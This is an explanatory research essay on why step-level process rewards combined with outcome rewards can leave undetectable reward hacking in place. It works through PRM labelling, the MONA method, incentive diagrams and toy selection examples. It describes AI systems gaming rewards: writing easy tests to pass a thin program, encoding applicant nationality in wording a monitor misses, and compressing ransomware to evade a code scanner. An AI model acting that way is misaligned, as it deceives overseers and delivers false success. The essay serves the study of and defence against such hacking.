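# Why step-level rewards can leave undetectable reward hacking in place when outcome rewards are also optimised

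## Step-level rewards, outcome rewards and undetectable reward hacking

Process supervision is a method of training AI systems, mainly language models, by scoring each step of their reasoning or action. The common alternative scores only the final result. Researchers proposed process supervision partly to guard against reward hacking, where a system gets high reward through behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. The intuition is that a system that has to satisfy a judge at every step has little room to cheat. But developers often reward both the steps and the final result, and a system trained this way may learn a strategy that is a hack as a whole even though each step looks acceptable.

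### Two ways to reward a solution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, some procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The model in training is the *policy*: a rule that takes the problem and the steps so far and chooses the next step. For a language model those steps are usually pieces of its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Rewards add up over an attempt, or *episode*, and their total is the *return*. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return. In a form close to that of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the policy should maximise the expected value of

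$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. An *outcome reward* sets every term except the last to zero; $r_T$ might be 1 if the answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Step rewards* give each term a score of its own. Under this objective a step profits from its own reward and also from every reward that comes after it.

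A real solution to a school arithmetic problem shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a solution from a model trained with feedback on final answers only. They picked it as an especially bad case. The right-hand column below applies their labelling rule, which counts everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect.

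| Step of the solution | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | 0 | 1 |
| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, twelve, is correct, so the outcome reward gives this solution a return of 1. A flawless solution would get the same return, so training doesn't favour either one. With step rewards, this solution also gets 1, but a flawless three-step solution would get 3.

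### Where the step scores come from

The *overseer* is the person or system that supplies the step rewards. People are too slow and expensive to read every step of a large training run, so developers train a *process reward model* (PRM) to predict the score a step deserves. A PRM learns from labelled steps, and *LeanPRM* (2026) still lists human annotators and the outcomes of sampled continuations as the two main sources of labels.

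The best-known human step labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition-style maths problems. They marked a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable in context, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to predict the label after each step. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct.

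Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did away with the human labeller. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate that potential by experiment. A second model, the "completer", takes the solution as far as the step in question and finishes it $N$ times; these continuations are called rollouts. The procedure then compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known correct answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share that match:

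$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with } a_j = a^*}{N}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step, so if six of them reach the right answer, the step has a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

In the solution to the problem about Tyrion's masks, the number 12 has already appeared by the end of the sentence about two days in a day, and almost any completer would copy it out as the answer. The rollout procedure would therefore very probably give that step a 1, although a human labeller gives it a 0.

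A PRM that learns from rollouts already carries outcome information. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that rollout labels turn a PRM into something close to a *value* model, which forecasts future reward from a given point, in this case whether the solution will end well. A PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. The two judgements can differ because the model completing the solution may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels depend heavily on which model does the completing.

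Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained one PRM on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. When each PRM had to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the rollout version did slightly better, with 65.9% correct answers on average against 64.9%. When each had to find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there was none, the rollout version scored 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The one-point difference is too small to rely on, but the 16-point gap is real, and the human-labelled PRM achieved it with less than a third of the data. This is the result one would expect if models learn more about answers than about steps from rollout labels.

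Later work has not removed this dependence on outcomes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the rollout estimate as still "anchored to the final target", and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same point about PRMs derived from outcome labels in other ways. Adding a rollout-based PRM to an outcome reward therefore provides less independent judgement than the word "process" suggests.

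Human labels are not entirely independent of the final answer either. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct answer to help them catch their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution, and their definition of a major mistake included any step that would have to be undone before the correct solution could be reached. But these people still judged the content of each step, using the answer as an aid, whereas a rollout label is based only on the answer.

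### The original case for supervising steps

In April 2022 the research organisation Ought published *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun. The idea is older, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

In the essay's safety argument, developers optimise a proxy because nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "avoid side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". The proxy does not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the proxy, and if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution raises it more easily than honest work does, some system will eventually do that. Supervising the process is meant to remove the proxy as a target for optimisation. People then trust the system because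 they understand each component and its role, just as astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the deployment plan and the modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun also had a more practical reason to supervise the process, since tasks like forecasting over decades provide hardly any outcomes to train on.

They thought a system could combine process-based and outcome-based training, and expected most real systems to do so. In one of their examples, every part of a question-answering system learns from human demonstrations except the part that writes search queries, which learns whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. They also expected systems to move steadily towards outcome-based training, because training all the parts together on a global metric nearly always improves that metric, though it also erodes the separate meaning of the parts. They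 still thought the world would probably be in good shape if systems were mostly process-based with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization". The essay offers little argument for this last claim, which is the one most vulnerable to the problem of hidden hacks, because a system can game even a small outcome reward through steps that may all look fine.

Later the same year, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published the first thorough experimental comparison of process and outcome supervision. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using several kinds of supervision. These ranged from having the model imitate human-written solutions (process) to having it generate its own solutions and training it on those that reached the right answer (outcome). They measured final-answer error and "trace error", the share of right-answer solutions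 in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

Imitation and outcome training had similar final-answer error rates, at 22.3% and 23.5%. Error rates for the reasoning differed more. The best model trained only on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, even when an outcome-trained reward model picked its best sample, compared with 3.8% for a model that imitated human solutions and then trained against a PRM.

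The contrast between those two figures is less clear than it looks. Trace error was measured on only 200 problems per model, and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters had to object and rises to 22.8% if one objection was enough, while the 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%. Training with an outcome-trained reward model also worked surprisingly well. It reduced trace error to 5.5% for a model that had seen almost no human reasoning, and to 3.4%, the lowest figure in the study, for one that had first learned to imitate it. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer.

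That finding probably depends a lot on the subject, school mathematics. A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that in other domains undesirable behaviour can improve the outcome. They give the example of an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Two details of the study bear directly on mixed rewards. First, when the researchers added outcome training to imitation, final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2% and trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. The rise was not statistically significant, so this early test of a mixture is inconclusive. Second, when training against the PRM, they treated each step as a separate episode: the model proposed 96 candidate steps, the procedure kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the solution continued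 from there. Earlier steps therefore received no credit for later rewards.

The safety argument for step-level rewards depends on each action being rewarded only for its own step. Suppose users rate each of an assistant's actions separately, and that rating is the action's only reward. An action that quietly shifts what users will want next month earns no extra reward for the shift, so training does not favour it. If the assistant instead maximises a sum that includes later satisfaction, the shift can increase its reward. The incentive argument against combined rewards starts from this difference.

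Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the experiment that made process supervision famous. They used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and far more human labels. For each of 500 held-out problems, they generated 1,860 solutions and used the PRM to select one, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. They also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. Accuracy was 72.9% with the PRM, 63.8% with an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% with a simple majority vote.

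They also concluded that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought. Since it also performed better, they said it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also increases capability. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, went further, claiming that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse.

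Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve the solver with reinforcement learning, and that "process supervision" in their paper refers to the training of the reward model. The solver stayed fixed, and the PRM only chose among its finished solutions. The experiment therefore supports the performance half of the negative alignment tax, for reward models in mathematics. The safety half is an argument that the experiment did not test under optimisation.

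Picking the best of 1,860 solutions is a mild form of optimisation, and the PRM held up well under it. On the easiest problems, the outcome-trained model's accuracy dropped slightly as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that larger pools contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM did not show this problem. But the candidates came from a fixed model that had not been trained to score well with the PRM, as it would be in reinforcement learning. The headline figure also counts correct final answers, so it does not measure whether the chosen reasoning was sound.

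All these numbers are long out of date as measures of mathematical ability. The experiments' design matters more, because developers later trained policies against PRMs, and Liu and colleagues report that they often combine the step scores with outcome rewards. Neither experiment shows how a PRM behaves as a safeguard in that setting.

### Hacks, overseers and detection

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In a *single-step hack*, the policy takes one undesired action that receives a high reward. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's false belief because users rate agreement highly. In a *multi-step hack*, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

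One of their test cases illustrates the second definition. A coding agent first writes tests for a task, then writes a program that has to pass them. It can write tests that are correct but far too easy, then a program that passes them and does little else. The easy tests alone would not earn the full return, and the bad program would fail proper tests, but the two together earn the full return.

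Whether a hack counts as multi-step depends partly on how training is set up, because the set-up determines where one step ends and the next begins. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. If the same agent submitted the tests and the program in a single output and received a single score, the trick would count as a single-step hack.

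Developers usually fix hacks by changing the reward so that the bad behaviour no longer increases it, which works only if somebody notices the behaviour. A hack is *undetectable* when the overseer in use does not distinguish it from acceptable behaviour, so the same hack can be undetectable to one overseer and obvious to another. A PRM that checks each test for correctness would approve the agent's easy tests, but a programmer who read the whole set next to the task description might quickly see the problem.

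Undetectable reward hacking is hard to demonstrate. To show that a hack occurred, researchers need a *ground truth*, a measure of the intended goal that they keep out of training and use only to judge the result, such as good tests that the agent never sees. Any hack they can report is therefore one that somebody could detect. Experiments imitate undetectable hacking by giving the overseer less information than the experimenter has.

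The harder case is a strategy that no available overseer could judge. Farquhar and colleagues point to move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy with a high return might be a discovery or a hack, and overseers may be unable to tell which.

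Much confusion about step rewards comes from treating three failures as one.

- **Fooling the step scorer.** A step is wrong and the scorer rates it highly. Lightman and colleagues print a probability problem in which two people swap coloured balls between bags; the solution counts five favourable cases where there are ten, and the PRM lets it through. Here the solver had merely made a slip. A policy in training against that PRM would have a reason to find more like it, and tests of PRMs have turned up plenty of such weaknesses.
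- **Hiding the reasoning.** The hack continues, but the written reasoning no longer reveals it. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' test cases, an agent decides on loan applications while a monitor watches its notes for any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent learns to encode the nationality in wording that the monitor does not flag, and then uses it in the decision.
- **Passing every step while the whole is a hack.** The scorer makes no mistake about any step, and nothing in the text is in code. Each of the coding agent's easy tests really is a correct test. What the designer would object to is the choice of those tests together with the program that follows.

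These cases therefore need different remedies. A more accurate scorer would catch the miscounted balls, and it might catch the coded notes if it could read the code. It would give the easy tests the same high scores, because those scores were already correct.

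## The incentive argument: why a combined reward can favour a hidden hack

Each of the coding agent's easy tests deserves its high score, and yet training may push the agent towards writing them. This doesn't require the agent to want to cheat, or even to plan. It is enough that developers add the two kinds of reward together and train in the usual way. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an incentive to follow "a process that looks good and *also* achieves a high outcome reward". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

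1. The developer trains the policy on a combined return, $R = \lambda S + O$. Here $S$ is the sum of the step scores, $O$ is the outcome reward, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much the step scores count.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the reward that comes after it. The opening moves of a strategy therefore become more or less frequent according to the return of the whole strategy.
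3. If two strategies have the same $S$, their returns differ only in $O$. Training favours the one with the higher $O$, whatever earned it.
4. An undetectable hack gets the same $S$ as acceptable work. If the hack also raises $O$, training favours the hack.

The scorer attaches each reward to one step, but the learning algorithm then spreads it over other parts of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. In its version with step rewards, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the sum of the normalised rewards for all the steps that end at or after it. In its version with only an outcome reward, every token in the answer gets the same normalised final reward. An earlier method described in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) combines the average step score and the correctness of the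 answer into one number at the last token. Every token in the answer then shares that number, so a sentence that sets up a hack gets as much credit as the sentence that exploits it.

Readers asked Farquhar and colleagues how their method differed from process supervision. The researchers replied that a developer can use step-level feedback and still propagate rewards backwards in time. Who supplies the feedback is largely a separate choice from how far back rewards are propagated.

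### A two-step example

Suppose the coding agent has two strategies (the numbers are invented). True quality here means the share of good, held-out tests that the final program passes.

| Strategy | $S$ | $O$ | Return | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests, then a serious program | 1.0 | 0.6 | $\lambda + 0.6$ | 0.6 |
| Easy but correct tests, then a thin program | 1.0 | 1.0 | $\lambda + 1.0$ | 0.2 |

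The easy tests return 0.4 more for every value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, the returns are 100.6 and 101. The step scores then make up nearly all of the reward but do not affect the choice. Theorems on reward shaping give general conditions under which added step rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

Now suppose the checker is slightly suspicious of the easy tests and scores them 0.9. Honest tests win when

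$$\lambda + 0.6 > 0.9\lambda + 1.0,$$

which means $\lambda > 4$. In general the weight has to exceed the hack's gain in outcome reward divided by its loss in step score:

$$\lambda > \frac{O_{\text{hack}} - O_{\text{honest}}}{S_{\text{honest}} - S_{\text{hack}}}.$$

If the checker scores the easy tests 0.99, the threshold rises to 40. The threshold rises without limit as the two step scores approach each other.

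Developers do choose weights below such thresholds. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics with process and outcome rewards in the proportions 0.9 to 0.1, 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9, which give $\lambda$ values of 9, 1 and about 0.11. In the coding example with a checker score of 0.9, only the first of these mixtures would favour honest tests. In their own coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues weighted the test-writing reward at 0.1 relative to the reward for the program. The test-quality score ran from 0 to 1, so it could change the return by at most 0.1. Even if the checker had marked down easy tests, the penalty might have been too small to prevent them. Their checker was designed to ignore coverage, so by this arithmetic a higher weight would not have helped either.

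Myopic optimisation trains each step only on its own reward, so the test-writing step now earns $\lambda \times 1.0$ whether it writes honest tests or easy ones. The reward for passing the tests still trains the program-writing step, but that step comes after the tests are written. If the checker instead scores the easy tests 0.9, honest tests earn more at any positive $\lambda$.

When the scores are equal, though, myopic training gives the agent no reason to switch to easy tests or to give them up. An agent that wrote many easy tests before training could keep writing them.

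### Which later events an agent has an incentive to control

At step $i$, the ordinary objective is to choose the action $a_i$ with the highest expected reward from that step to the last one:

$$\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\,\right],$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. The myopic objective keeps only the first term:

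$$\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_i\,\right].$$

This is the ordinary objective with $\gamma = 0$. Milder discounting doesn't solve the problem. In the two-step example, easy tests give the first step an extra $0.4\gamma$, which is positive for every $\gamma$ above zero.

A purely myopic agent might be useless at tasks that take many steps. MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues propose, therefore adds a second term to the immediate reward, giving $r^I + r^A$, where $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but it learns this from the overseer's judgement of what will help, rather than from whatever turned out to raise the return, as in ordinary training.

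To make the difference precise, they use a framework from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. A *causal influence diagram* has arrows showing what affects what, with special nodes for the agent's decision $D$ and for its utility $U$, the quantity it maximises. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

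$pa^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. Roughly, the incentive exists if the agent's choice would matter even when it could influence only $X$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

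The main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, the user's later opinions no longer affect its reward.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies the same test to each action in a sequence. In its diagram, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ leads to. When an ordinary agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on all the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. A MONA agent has one only on $s_i$ and the two parts of its immediate reward, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The proof follows the arrows. Under ordinary training, each later reward lies at the end of a chain

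$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j.$$

For the coding agent, the chain runs from the tests through the program to the test results. Under MONA, the utility for action $a_i$ does not include later rewards, and no arrows lead from those rewards to anything it does include, so the chain never reaches the utility.

The theorem's result about MONA holds for any system that fits the diagram, but its result about ordinary training is weaker than its wording suggests. The criterion of Everitt and colleagues only establishes that an incentive is possible, meaning that at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the arrows produces it. They also warn that the framework can't compare the strength of different incentives. The theorem also doesn't distinguish hacks from good plans, since an ordinary agent that writes thorough tests because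 they will help it write a better program is using the same chain.

A system that fits the MONA diagram may still hack. Farquhar and colleagues include a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path, with a return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, a myopic agent could begin a multi-step hack because the first step happens to score well immediately. They judge this far less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, which seems right, but they don't prove it. An agent might also have goals that its training never directly rewarded, and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later.

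### How a rare hack becomes common

The two-step example compares finished strategies, but a hack may be very rare when training starts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's attempts at a task are honest, and a quarter of those succeed. Another 19% are hacks that the overseer catches. The remaining 1% are hidden hacks, which always succeed. A success earns 1, and everything else earns 0. In this example, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its mean reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

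| Round | Honest | Caught hacks | Hidden hacks | Mean reward | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.21 | 20% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.29 | 24% |
| 2 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.38 | 21% |
| 3 | 56% | 0% | 44% | 0.58 | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 0% | 76% | 0.82 | 6% |

After one round, the hacks that the overseer can catch have disappeared and reward has risen. Genuine successes have also risen, because honest attempts have replaced those hacks. An engineer watching the rate of caught hacks would conclude that the overseer had worked. By the fourth round, the model earns nearly four times its original reward but solves the task less than a third as often.

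A hidden hack earns four times as much reward as the average honest attempt, so the ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts quadruples each round, from 1:80 to 4:80, then 16:80, and so on.

This is more than a convenient toy rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that under an idealised form of gradient training, a strategy with share $w_i$ and reward $r_i$ grows at the rate

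$$\dot{w}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward. This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe competing types in a population, and multiplying and rescaling is a version of it in separate rounds. Standard gradient training follows a distorted form of the equation, but the best-rewarded strategies still take over. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works upwards from parameter updates to the competition between strategies in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It finds the replicator form, to a first approximation, for the way individual solutions compete within a strategy.

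The example is more reliable about the direction of change than about its speed. A round doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps, and the growth rate depends on how the step scores enter the calculation. If honest attempts and hidden hacks both receive an extra step score of 1, the ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts grows by a factor of only 1.6 per round (2 divided by 1.25), and hidden hacks don't become the majority until the tenth round.

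The rise and fall in genuine successes also has a general form. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the responses that a checker accepts into correct ones and hacks. If $p$ is the share of all responses that the checker accepts and $q$ is the hacked share of those, the share of correct responses is $p_G = p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}.$$

The expected reward depends only on $p$. Training can raise $p$ and $q$ together, and correct responses become rarer once the second term outweighs the first. In the table, this happens after the first round. A run that looks healthy at an early check can therefore produce fewer correct responses later without any change in the reward.

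The example assumes that honest attempts never get better, which is a large assumption because training is meant to improve them. Suppose the honest success rate is 25% in the first round, then 50%, 75% and 100%. Hidden hacks then grow to 5%, 9% and 12% and stop there. If the honest success rate rises more slowly, from 25% to 40% over the four rounds, hidden hacks still reach 54%. Hidden hacks therefore spread most on tasks where honest success is rare or slow to come. Even when honest attempts always succeed, the reward doesn't remove the hacks that are already there, because both kinds of attempt now get full marks.

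### Four conditions

The argument depends on all of the following:

- The outcome measure is flawed, so that some undesired strategy scores higher on it than the honest work the policy is capable of.
- The step scorer has a blind spot that covers this strategy.
- The policy finds the strategy while exploring.
- Training carries credit for later rewards back to earlier steps.

Whether an outcome measure is flawed depends on what the designer wants. A proof checker measures almost perfectly whether a formal proof is valid. A final-answer check in school arithmetic measures correct answers well but sound reasoning less well, as the problem about Tyrion's masks showed. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy. A trustworthy verifier is hard to get for more open-ended work, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*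 (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) argues that perfect verification of complex environments is infeasible.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones earns less than an agent that also passes the wrong ones and scores well with the reward model. The essay predicts that such gaps will get harder to close as companies train on harder tasks.

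Overseers can miss reward hacking even when training puts no pressure on the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models on three tasks, each time with a deliberately wrong outcome reward, and trained control models on the correct reward. They did not score the chain of thought. By the end of training, the models with the wrong reward hacked in 87% of their outputs on average, against 5% for the controls, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In one task, the models had to keep to a word limit but earned reward for exceeding it. Some of their answers were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it.

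An overseer that scored this reasoning step by step might well have approved of it. But the hacks were easier to hide in this experiment than they would be under real oversight, because the monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Anyone who counted the words would have caught the overlong answers immediately. The rewards were also stranger than most developers' mistakes. The coding reward, for example, was given only to programs that failed at least one test.

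Exploration is probably the condition that fails most often in practice. A policy can't learn a hack it never tries, and *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without learning various hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would take off, because the training set-up and chance also mattered. Sampling more attempts per problem brought hacking on sooner, as would be expected if the main difficulty is finding the hack. If 1% of attempts contain a hidden hack, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including one, and a group of 64 about 47%. Presenting the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Changing the curriculum and identifying risky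 problems in advance delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%. These results cover only hacks that the researchers could detect, and hacks that are harder to detect might behave differently.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern within single sessions, in which models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory that persisted between games. Models often needed several games to discover that they could access the hidden solution, but once a model had used the hack, it almost always used it again. The models' weights did not change between games, so this is not evidence about training, but it does suggest that discovering the hack is harder than repeating it.

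A multi-step hack should be harder for the coding agent to discover, since its parts have to occur together. But training could move the agent towards the full hack gradually, because tests that are only a little too easy already raise the pass rate of an ordinary program.

Backward credit is the condition that developers control most directly. Algorithms such as GRPO carry credit backwards by default, and myopic optimisation stops this between steps but not within a step. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* points out that if a model thinks for five hours and then proposes to send an email, the proposal is the outcome of a process that nobody has supervised. In the essay's scheme, auditors judge a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each judgement updates the model only on what it did since the previous step ended. Training then can't reinforce a strategy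 because of what it achieved in the real world. It can still reinforce thinking about how to make a proposal look better to its judges than it is, which the essay accepts as a much smaller danger. Single-step hacks also remain possible, because credit still flows backwards within a step.

### Would a better step scorer be enough?

Developers might be able to fix this problem by replacing a poor step scorer with a better one. The new scorer wouldn't need to be perfect, but it would need to mark the hack down by more than the hack's gain in outcome reward divided by $\lambda$. In the two-step example, a checker that scored coverage as well as correctness could give the honest tests the higher combined reward. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised developers in 2025 to improve monitoring and detection before resorting to MONA, which they thought the systems of the time probably didn't need.

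But scoring coverage is closer to judging a strategy than judging a step. To determine whether ten correct tests are too easy, a checker has to compare the whole set with the task and identify what kind of program could pass. Step-level scoring was appealing partly because single actions are easier to judge than long sequences, and a checker that has to follow the whole plan loses some of that advantage.

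A large weight on the step score also amplifies the scorer's other errors. When the step scores differ by only 0.01, $\lambda$ has to exceed 40 for honest tests to earn the higher return. At that weight, any other error that gives the policy an undeserved 0.01 in step score adds 0.4 to the return, as much as the original hack does. Learned scorers have errors of this kind. *VeriGate* warns that PRMs can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to reward hacking. Raising the weight may therefore replace a multi-step hack with a single-step one.

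Improving the scorer's catch rate also helps less than one might hope. In the selection example, if a better overseer misses only a tenth as many hacks, hidden hacks start at 0.1% of attempts. They still make up 24% after four rounds, 56% after five and 84% after six, so the improvement delays their spread by less than two rounds. A better scorer can still be enough if honest skill catches up during that delay, or if the hack becomes so rare that the policy never samples it.

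The remaining difficulty is that the policy adapts to the scorer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent in training to make money that discovers it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches this, and the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner flags its code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a capable agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. It would then get the same step score as for honest work and still earn the hack's outcome reward. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer already thought compression useful, even if nobody had anticipated this way of evading the scanner.

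## What the theorems say about adding step rewards to an outcome reward

Researchers were adding step rewards to outcome rewards long before language models existed. They call this *reward shaping* and use it because a reward that arrives only at the end gives a learner little guidance. The added rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

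### Step rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this problem. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the text so far. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

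where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, illustrates the difference with a small version of the bicycle problem. Each move loses 1 point, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that collects the 100 points at the goal. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 per move towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 points, so the round trip loses 2.

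The cancellation holds for any path. Over three steps, the discounted step rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. In finite episodes, the potential also has to be zero at every end state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, however bad the potential is.

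It also stays the same however good the potential is. Suppose a checker correctly scores the coding agent's easy tests as a bad sign. In this invented example, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the checker rates the state of the work at 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after honest tests and 0.2 after easy ones, then 0.8 after the serious program and 0.1 after the thin one.

| | Honest tests, serious program | Easy tests, thin program |
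|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Writing the program | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Submitting (potential falls to 0) | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Sum of step rewards | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Return | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The easy tests still earn 0.4 more reward overall, exactly as they would without the checker. The agent loses step reward when it writes them but makes up the difference at the end, when the honest agent loses a higher rating.

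A developer could leave out the last deduction. The step rewards would then add up to 0.3 for the honest work and −0.4 for the hack, so the honest work would earn a higher total reward, 0.9 compared with 0.6. But the checker's final rating would then act as a second outcome reward, and the agent would gain from anything that raised it.

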